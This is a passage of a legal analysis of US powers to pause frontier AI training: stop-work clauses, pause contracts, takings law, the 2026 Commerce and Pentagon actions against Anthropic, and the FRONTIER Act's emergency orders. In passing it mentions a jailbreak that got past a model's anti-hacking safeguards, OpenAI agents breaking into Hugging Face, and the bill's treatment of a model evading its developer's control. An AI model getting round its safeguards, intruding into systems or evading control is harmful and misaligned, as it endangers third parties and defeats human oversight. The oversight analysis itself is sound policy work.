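GE lost largely because a company can get a hearing by refusing to comply with a cleanup order. The public can tolerate a refusal because the EPA can send in its own contractors. If a developer refused to stop a training run, the regulator could not stop it directly, and the danger would continue until a court intervened. A halt order would therefore have to bind the developer immediately, so a bill with a review bar, such as the FRONTIER Act, could not rely on the reasoning in GE's case. The government would have to defend the bill under the emergency exception in *Hodel*, and a court would want to know how soon after the order the developer could get a hearing.

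Reimbursement would also be hard to apply to a training pause. Under the Superfund law, a company can recover its cleanup costs, which it can document with invoices, but not lost business. A developer that pauses a training run mostly loses time, although some government contracts pay for a pause.

The fines would also need to be much larger. If a month's halt cost a developer $300 million, or $10 million a day, a fine of $71,545 a day would be less than 1% of what the developer saved by continuing to train.

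## Stop-work clauses in government contracts: a pause the government pays for

Unlike the EPA, an agency that is a company's customer can halt the company's work without showing any danger, as long as it pays for the interruption. This power comes from a clause in the contract the company signed.

### What the clause allows

*52.242-15 Stop-Work Order* (1989) is the usual clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rules for federal purchasing. It allows the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, to order the company in writing to stop all or part of the work for up to 90 days, or longer if the company agrees. The company must obey immediately and take reasonable steps to keep its costs down. Before the order runs out, the officer must either cancel it or terminate the work. If the officer does neither, the order expires and the company resumes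 work.

The codified *Subpart 42.13* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation gives engineering breakthroughs and changes of programme as reasons for a stop-work order. Someone senior to the contracting officer must approve the order, but the company has no right to a hearing first. The officer should promptly discuss the order with the company and change it if necessary. Once the government has decided to terminate the contract, the officer cannot use a stop-work order in place of a termination notice. Agencies do not have to include the stop-work clause in their contracts.

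The clause remained in the government's purchasing rules after a rewrite that President Trump ordered in April 2025. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 42*, told buyers at the General Services Administration that the rules on stop-work orders had been shortened and moved to subpart 42.10. The only clause reworded in that part of the FAR was the one on penalties for unallowable costs. The Defense Department adopted the rewritten part in March 2026 (DoD, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42*, 2026). Agencies are using the new text while the government turns it into formal regulations. By late September 2026, the government had started eight of the twelve rulemakings this requires, but not the one covering stop-work orders, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

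### A claim with numbers

If the pause makes the contract slower or more expensive to perform, the government owes the company an equitable adjustment, meaning more time, more money or both. The company must assert its right to the adjustment within 30 days after the pause ends, although the contracting officer can accept a later claim if it arrives before final payment.

Suppose a company is training a model for a federal agency at a fixed price. The agency issues a stop-work order on March 1 and cancels it 60 days later, on April 30. The company rents 2,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $96,000 a day, and after 20 days it finds another user for half of them. It also has 30 engineers on the project, who cost $1,500 a day each, and after 10 days it moves 20 of them to other work.

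| Cost of the pause | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All chips idle | 20 days × $96,000 | $1,920,000 |
| Half the chips idle | 40 days × $48,000 | $1,920,000 |
| All engineers waiting | 10 days × $45,000 | $450,000 |
| Ten engineers waiting | 50 days × $15,000 | $750,000 |
| Restarting and testing the run | estimate | $160,000 |
| Total | | $5,200,000 |

Companies can normally add profit to an equitable adjustment, and at 10% the claim comes to $5.72 million. The company would also ask for about 65 more days to deliver the model, 60 for the pause and five for the restart. It must assert its right to the adjustment by May 30.

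The contracting officer might reply that the company should have found another user for the chips ten days sooner, which would have saved $480,000. If they cannot agree, the company can submit a formal claim under the Contract Disputes Act. For a claim this large, the officer has 60 days to decide or to say when a decision will come. The company can then appeal to a board of contract judges or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The company earns interest while it waits, but a contested claim can take years.

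The adjustment covers only the added cost of performing this contract. If a competitor released a similar model during the 60 days and won the company's other customers, the company could not claim compensation for losing them.

If the agency terminates the work instead of restarting it, it must also allow reasonable costs that resulted from the stop-work order, even if it terminates because the company defaulted. None of the regulators described so far owes a company similar compensation for stopping its work.

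### The foreign-aid orders of 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that paused foreign development aid for 90 days while officials reviewed it. Four days later the State Department told its staff to issue stop-work orders. The orders went to many of the department's contractors and nearly all those of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), according to *Best Practices for Navigating Contract Disruptions Under the New Administration*, a guide from the law firm Thompson Hine. The government halted work around the world within days and did not have to make a case against any individual contractor.

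*Three Steps for Contractors Facing Stop Work and Termination Orders*, a guide from another law firm, Fox Rothschild, told contractors that a paused contract remained in effect and entitled them to more time and compensation. But many had not been paid for work they had finished before the pause. Some sued, along with non-profits that received grants. On February 13, federal judge Amir Ali temporarily barred the government from enforcing the blanket freeze. When the money still did not arrive, he gave officials until the end of February 26 to pay for work completed before his first order. The government put the bill at nearly $2 billion and said it could not pay that quickly.

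The government asked the Supreme Court to cancel Ali's order. On March 5 the Court refused, five to four. The order's deadline had passed by then, and the Court told Ali to clarify what the government had to pay. Meanwhile the administration had decided to end nearly 5,800 of USAID's contracts and grants and keep about 500, so for most recipients the pause had become a termination in less than five weeks.

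These companies were arguing over ordinary invoices. A claim for the cost of a pause is harder to document and easier to dispute, so it would probably take longer to collect. A small contractor can run out of cash while it waits, even if it is certain to win.

### Why the clause would not stop a commercial training run

In June and July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. At least two, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, were "other transaction" agreements for developing prototypes. The FAR does not govern these agreements, so they would have a similar stop-work clause only if the two sides had chosen to include one.

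Even then, a contracting officer could stop only the work the agreement called for. If OpenAI was adapting a model for military planners, the department could halt that project, but not the training of OpenAI's next commercial model. (The Pentagon's later designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk rested on other laws.)

The department could threaten to cancel an agreement unless the developer also paused its commercial training, but a $200 million agreement would not give it much leverage. If a halt costs the developer $10 million a day, 20 days would cost as much as the agreement is worth.

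### A contract that would

For the government to pause commercial training under a contract, it would have to buy that right separately. Electricity grid operators already buy something similar. They pay factories a standing fee to be ready to use less power when the grid is short of it. A pause contract for AI might work like this:

- The government pays a monthly fee for the right to pause any training run above a stated size, and an agreed daily rate whenever it uses that right.
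- It can call a pause for any reason, up to 30 days a year in total. The developer must stop within an hour of receiving notice.
- During a pause, the developer may not train the checkpoint elsewhere or put it to internal use, and inspectors can check the computer logs.
- The government deposits enough money for a full 30-day pause with a third party, who pays the developer each week.

The deposit is meant to prevent what happened to the aid contractors. It would also help the contract comply with the Antideficiency Act, which generally bars officials from committing the government to spend money Congress has not provided.

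A stop-work clause would be faster than a regulator's order because nobody would have to prove that a half-trained model was dangerous, the question most likely to cause delay. Officials could pause a run over a worrying test result, investigate for two weeks and let it resume, without accusing the developer of anything. A developer would also have less reason to hide a bad result if the government paid for the pause that followed.

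The daily rate is difficult to set. Suppose a pause costs the developer $10 million a day and the agreed rate is $7 million. A 30-day pause would leave the developer $90 million short. If there is a 10% chance of such a pause in any year, the expected shortfall is $9 million a year, so the developer should want a standing fee of at least $750,000 a month. The government would expect to spend about $30 million a year on each developer, made up of $9 million in fees and an average of $21 million in daily payments. But it would have to keep $210 million on deposit for each developer, or more than $1 billion for five.

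If the rate were $12 million, the developer would profit by $60 million from a 30-day pause and would have a reason to provoke one. Even a rate of $7 million could be too generous if a run was going badly. A developer whose chips kept failing might be glad to have the government pay for a month of repairs. Officials would struggle to detect this, because the developer knows far more about the run than they do.

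A pause contract would need a record of each run's schedule and failures from before the pause, so that the government paid only for time the developer would otherwise have used. Grid programmes that pay customers to use less electricity also depend on an accurate record of normal use. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found that a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, had turned down its own generator while a grid programme was measuring its normal demand, so the mill drew more power from the grid than usual. It later collected payments for "reducing" its demand to the ordinary level, and in 2013 it agreed to a $10 million penalty.

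The biggest weakness of a pause contract is that the developer has to agree to it. A company that expects to be paused often, or that thinks it is close to an important advance, has the most reason to refuse or to let the contract run out. A developer that has signed could also break the contract. Courts usually award money for a breach rather than order performance, and a developer might decide that keeping its lead was worth paying the damages. The government could still use pause contracts for uncertain cases and early warnings, but it would need a legal power to compel a developer that refuses to stop.

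### Whether a compulsory halt must be paid for

If Congress created that power, developers would probably argue that the Constitution entitled them to payment as well. The Fifth Amendment says that private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". This protection is separate from the right to due process, so an agency can follow a fair procedure and still owe money if its action amounts to taking property.

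The government has to pay when it seizes land for a road, but usually not when it only restricts what owners can do with their property, unless the restriction goes too far. The main test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station, a protected landmark. The Supreme Court considered the economic effect on the owner, how far the restriction interfered with the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. It ruled for the city because the owner could go on running the station as before, and because the Court looked at the property as a whole rather than only at the space above the roof.

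A developer would probably lose under this test if the halt was short. A month's halt that cost $300 million would equal only 0.1% of the value of a company worth $300 billion. A developer that began a run after Congress passed the law could hardly claim the halt was unexpected. A halt meant to prevent serious harm also looks less like a taking than a seizure of property for government use does.

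An older case is closer to a halt order. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to jobs the war effort needed. The mines stayed closed for more than two years. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the owners were not entitled to compensation, in part because the government had not occupied or used the mines. The Court also took the war into account, so the case supports a peacetime halt less strongly.

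In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners challenged a 32-month ban on most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe, which a planning agency had imposed while it worked out how to protect the lake. They argued that a ban on all use was automatically a taking, however long it lasted. The Court disagreed and said that judges should apply the *Penn Central* test, with duration as one factor. It worried that agencies would rush their decisions if they had to pay for every delay, but it suggested that a ban of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

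That reasoning fits land better than AI. The Court observed that land recovers its value once a ban ends, but a checkpoint might not, because a model that would have been among the best in March could be hard to sell a year later. A developer could argue that a year's halt had destroyed the checkpoint's value rather than delayed its use. The government would answer that the developer still had its chips, data and staff, and that the checkpoint was only one part of its business. The government has much the stronger argument if the halt lasts a few weeks, but a halt of a year or more could lead to a serious claim.

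### When the order was unlawful

A developer might also seek payment by arguing that the regulator had no authority to stop it. Courts have traditionally said that an official's unauthorized act cannot be a taking. Under that rule, the developer could ask a judge to cancel the order but could not use the Fifth Amendment to recover its losses. Oddly, a developer may therefore be able to claim compensation for a lawful order but not for an unlawful one.

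The Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024) narrowed the gap. In March 2020 Congress banned certain evictions for 120 days because of the pandemic. After that ban expired, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued its own nationwide ban. The Supreme Court ended it in August 2021 because the CDC had exceeded its authority. Landlords sued for compensation. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case because the ban had been unauthorized, according to Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Takings Case on Eviction Moratorium*.

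The appeals court reversed that decision, two to one. It held that the CDC's order could count as authorized for a takings claim, even though it was unlawful, because the agency had issued it in good faith as part of its normal duties. The landlords could continue their case but had not yet won any money.

The full court refused the government's request to reconsider on June 6, 2025. Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, writing that the Supreme Court had "consistently held" the opposite about unauthorized acts, according to Inverse Condemnation's *Here's the latest in a case we've been following* (2025). Judge Raymond Chen agreed with the ruling but called the dissent's reading reasonable and said only the Supreme Court could settle the matter, according to Bisnow, a property news site, which also reported that the government could face billions of dollars in claims. In the Solicitor General's *Application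 for a Further Extension of Time* (2025), the government asked for until November 3 to seek Supreme Court review. It then gave up, according to the National Apartment Association's *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*.

The Federal Circuit hears appeals in most large takings claims against the federal government, so after *Darby*, a developer whose halt order a court had struck down could no longer lose simply because the regulator had misread its statute. But the landlords had a stronger claim than a developer would, because the CDC had forced them to let tenants stay in their buildings. The Federal Circuit treated this as a physical occupation, for which the government generally has to pay. An order to stop training does not put anyone in the developer's data centre, so the developer would still have to satisfy the *Penn Central* test. An order to hand the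 checkpoint over to the government would be much closer to a physical taking.

Even if the Constitution does not require compensation, Congress could choose to cover a developer's documented costs when a reviewer finds that a halt was a mistake. That would be cheaper than paying for every halt, and a developer could not profit from a justified one. It might also make officials hesitate, depending on whose budget the money comes from. The Treasury pays takings judgments from a general fund, whereas an agency that loses a contract dispute is supposed to repay that fund from its own budget. If the regulator had to pay for mistaken halts with money meant for its inspectors, it would have a reason to wait for more proof than the law requires.

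## Orders the US government has already served on an AI developer

No US agency has a power designed to halt AI training, but in 2026 two departments used older laws to restrict Anthropic, the developer of Claude, without first giving it a hearing. In March the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, excluded the company from its supply chain. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two most powerful models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that by then one department considered Anthropic too dangerous for the government to use, while another considered it too dangerous for foreigners.

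### The Commerce Department's letter

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. This included foreign citizens working for Anthropic in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

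Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger.

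The dispute concerned a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon. He said the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood the method, a user asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too.

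Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. He told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic had no hearing, so nobody independent compared that assessment with the company's account.

If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, an order against Anthropic alone made little sense, because a foreign spy could have used that model instead. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities. The government's best answer is that Anthropic had refused to address a known flaw, but the letter's stated reason was foreign military intelligence, not the company's conduct.

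### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS usually changes export rules by publishing a regulation. It can also inform a single company in writing that a particular export now requires a licence. The requirement binds the company immediately, without public comment or a hearing. The Commerce Department does not publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

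An "is informed" letter gets very little review at any stage. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine export licence applications, but Kessler said that BIS did not need their approval for such a letter and had not put this one through that process. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on court review. A company that sues generally has to show that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

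Anthropic could reasonably have argued that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a list of countries that includes China and Russia, but his letter also covered Canadians. He also cited a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Both require an export. When a foreign user sends Fable 5 a question over the internet and gets an answer, the model stays on its servers, whereas a chip sold to China leaves the country.

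In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the existing law did not cover it.

The government could reply that access is enough to copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the existing rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The letter was easier to justify for foreign employees who could handle the models' parameters directly, but they were a tiny fraction of the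 people it cut off.

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the company.

### Negotiating the models' return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government.

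The letter was in force for 18 days. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had resolved the original concern about jailbreaks. Anthropic had to negotiate without a published standard to meet, much as the NRC had no settled test for letting the Peach Bottom reactors restart. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government relied on blunt tools because it had no standard way to evaluate a model or apply a more limited remedy.

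### OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release. The order stated that it did not authorize compulsory licensing. On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch by July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

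The center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's stated reason was that the limited launch was a short-term step towards wider release. Its actual motive is hard to know, but Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. OpenAI was bargaining with an agency that might be able to compel it to act, as companies do in a voluntary recall. It had no order to appeal, and outsiders could not see what evidence had justified the 12-day delay.

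### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic let the military use Claude for many purposes, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that he threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

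Anthropic refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, "effective immediately". Some agencies blocked Claude that day, and the National Nuclear Security Administration later sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

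Anthropic received formal notice by email on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination. The supporting documents arrived on March 19, ten days after Anthropic sued. Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to stop it working, as the D.C. Circuit read the Act |
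| Required before exclusion | Consultation, written findings and notice to Congress | Notice to the company and a chance to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27, 2026 | Anthropic lost, 2–1, on September 25, 2026 |

### The ruling in California

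The government's main evidence was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The California court found that Anthropic could not do this, because it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

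The court concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. It pointed out that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security. The day after he signed it, Michael emailed Anthropic about a possible contract, writing "I think we are very close here". The court also held that the government had to give Anthropic a chance to respond before acting, that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with it. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

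### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic a stay on April 8. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during an active conflict. The court agreed to hear the case quickly, but its decision came 200 days after Anthropic sued.

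Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the reasoning. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 Act did not require a bad motive. Anthropic said it could not switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the company shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

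Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the Act lists manipulation alongside words such as "sabotage", she read the term as covering deception, which would not include a supplier's openly stating and enforcing its terms. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation.

Henderson had the better reading. Every developer shapes its models in training, and most software companies limit how customers may use their products, so the majority's definition could cover almost any supplier that disagreed with the Pentagon. The majority was right that testing might miss a hidden flaw in a new version of Claude, but it might equally miss one in a competitor's model.

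The ruling on notice matters most for a future halt order. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had falsely claimed urgency to avoid giving it notice. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had responded after March 19 and Hegseth had rejected its objections on June 3. By that logic, an agency can skip the required notice, reject the company's objections later, and cite that rejection as proof that an earlier response would have made no difference.

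The claim of urgency was also doubtful, since the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. It could reasonably argue that replacing the software would take time and that it should not become more dependent on Claude in the meantime. But it had been negotiating with Anthropic for months and could probably have waited a little longer for a written answer.

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of section 3252, which defines risk more narrowly. But the different statutes only partly explain the disagreement, because the two courts considered the same events and reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had retaliated and whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first.

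On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch since 2018. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

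### What these powers could do to a training run

Neither department ordered Anthropic to stop training. Export law controls what goes abroad or to foreigners, and the supply-chain statutes control what the government and its contractors buy. A developer could comply with both kinds of order and keep training its next model in an American data centre.

An "is informed" letter could still disrupt a run by barring foreign employees from working with the checkpoint. If 40 of the 100 engineers on a run were foreign citizens without permanent residence, the developer would have to continue with the other 60 or pause. Such a letter would be a poor substitute for a halt order, because the regulator could not be sure that training would stop and the letter might exclude the people best able to fix the problem. Rozenshtein made the same point about the June letter. Two weeks passed before Lutnick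 let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again.

The California ruling shows how officials can undermine their own order. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and barely discussed what Claude might do, which helped the company prove retaliation. An official halting a training run would be safer stating only the technical findings and what the developer must do to resume. Even a carefully written halt law would offer developers limited protection if officials could avoid its procedures by sending an export letter. A clause in the FRONTIER Act is meant to close that gap.

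## The FRONTIER Act's emergency order, clause by clause

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt work on a dangerous AI model and would bar other federal officials, including the President, from doing so by other means. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with two more cosponsors from each party, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill was introduced seven weeks after the first discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic during those weeks.

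LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By early December, Trahan had put forward a revised version. The reported changes are outside section 8, whose July text is the most detailed US design for an AI halt order.

### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

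- gives help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

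The word "imminent" adds little, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A model can pose a present risk of a disaster that nobody expects for a year. The pipeline law is stricter, since it requires a substantial likelihood of serious harm occurring before a formal proceeding could finish. A court might read more urgency into the FRONTIER Act's wording, but the EPA's experience with "imminent" hazards at waste sites suggests it might not.

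In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the bill had been law, the Secretary could have considered an order based on whether continuing to develop or use the model posed a foreseeable and material risk of an incident causing $1 billion of damage. The Secretary would not have had to show that the break-in itself did that much damage.

The definitions leave some doubt about whether a model counts as a frontier model early in its training run. A frontier model is one that "was trained using" more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations and gets an alarming test result a tenth of the way through. Training has used only half the threshold by then, so the developer could argue that no frontier model exists yet. The government could answer that the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a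 company that has "initiated the training of" such a model. Congress could settle the point by counting the computation a developer plans to use toward the threshold.

### The provisional order

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. To issue it, the Secretary needs to make only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The full written finding and any technical assessment can come later.

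The developer would normally get notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger left no time for it, but would have to give the reasons in writing when serving the order and offer a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

Every order must name the model, describe the dangerous activity and state the criteria for lifting the restrictions. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also explain how. When regulators shut down Peach Bottom and New York Helicopter Charter, the owners had no such list.

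The Secretary could also limit an order to certain people, uses or means of access, or make it apply only while specified safeguards were missing. An order could therefore ban training with live internet access, or stop a developer from using a model for AI research while allowing safety tests to continue.

A provisional order could last at most 45 days. The Secretary could not issue another against the same or substantially similar activity unless the facts were "materially different". This would write the rule from *SEC v. Sloan* into the statute. But the Act doesn't define a material difference, so the two sides could still argue about whether a slightly higher score on a dangerous-capability test justified a second order.

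### From the hearing to a final order

The developer has ten days after receiving the order to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after the application to hold it and rule. The provisional order lapses seven days after the ruling if that comes before day 45.

To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The Secretary must also have ruled on the developer's application, or the ten days must have passed without an application. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

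| Step | Developer applies on day 10 | Developer applies on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer receives the order, which takes effect | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Congress receives a copy | By day 3 | By day 3 |
| Secretary rules after the hearing | By day 40 | By day 31 |
| Provisional order lapses | By day 45 | By day 38 |
| Time left for a final order after the latest possible ruling | 5 days | 7 days |
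| Final order lapses if issued on the last full day and not renewed | Day 134 | Day 127 |

A developer gains about a week by applying at once and loses little, because the hearing may still be weeks away. A developer that never applies is worse off, since the Secretary could issue a final order as soon as the ten days have passed.

The deadlines put the risk of delay on the government, as the coal mining law does. If the developer has applied and the Secretary has not ruled by day 45, the provisional order lapses, no final order can follow, and the same facts cannot support another provisional order. Pilots stayed grounded when the NTSB furloughed its judges in 2025, but in a similar shutdown at the Commerce Department, the order against a developer that had applied would eventually lapse.

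The developer could also apply to the Secretary to rescind the order, and would get an answer within 14 days. If it applied on the day it received the order, it would have a decision more than two weeks before the deadline for a hearing ruling. This route would best suit a developer that had already fixed the problem, because the bill does not place the burden of proof on the Secretary for such an application.

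At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer all the information behind the order. By contrast, Samuel Sloan had to dispute the SEC's reasons without seeing them, and someone who asks the NRC to set aside an order's immediate effect cannot demand the agency's files. The bill does not define adequate evidence, so a hearing officer would probably borrow the NRC's meaning, which is close to probable cause.

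But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would be judging the Secretary's own order. Aviation law gives that job to a separate agency. The bill also leaves unclear what happens if the Secretary fails to produce adequate evidence. It mentions orders "set aside" under the hearing clause, but that clause does not require the Secretary to end the order. A developer that won might have to wait seven days for the order to lapse, though it would still be much better off than Joseph Shea was after he won before the NRC's licensing board.

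If the Secretary has published methods for judging these risks, the staff must apply them in a technical assessment before the Secretary makes the full finding. The bill requires no assessment without published methods, so a Secretary who wanted to move quickly would have a reason not to publish any. The Secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but does not need that official's agreement.

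### No court review until the final order

A court could review a provisional order only after the Secretary had issued a final one, and could then examine both together. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer would ordinarily never get a ruling on whether the order was justified. At $10 million a day, a 45-day halt would cost $450 million.

If a developer disobeyed a provisional order, section 8 would let the Attorney General go to court, and the judge would have to order compliance on proof of an actual or threatened violation. Because the bill bars review of a provisional order, the judge apparently could not consider whether the danger was real. This is harsher than the Superfund law, which lets a company refuse a cleanup order and make its arguments when the EPA sues.

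This bar is the part of section 8 most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In *Hodel*, a mine operator could go to court as soon as the Secretary of the Interior refused temporary relief. In *FDIC v. Mallen*, the Supreme Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision, but a grand jury had already found probable cause against the banker. Congress could reduce the risk by letting a judge suspend a provisional order that lacked adequate evidence.

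The bill preserves lawsuits claiming that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. These suits resemble the early challenge that the Supreme Court allowed in *Axon*. It is less clear whether a developer could sue at once over a single order. A developer might claim, for example, that officials were punishing it for its public statements, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon. Courts usually require very clear wording before finding that Congress has barred a constitutional claim, so the developer would have a reasonable argument that it could sue immediately.

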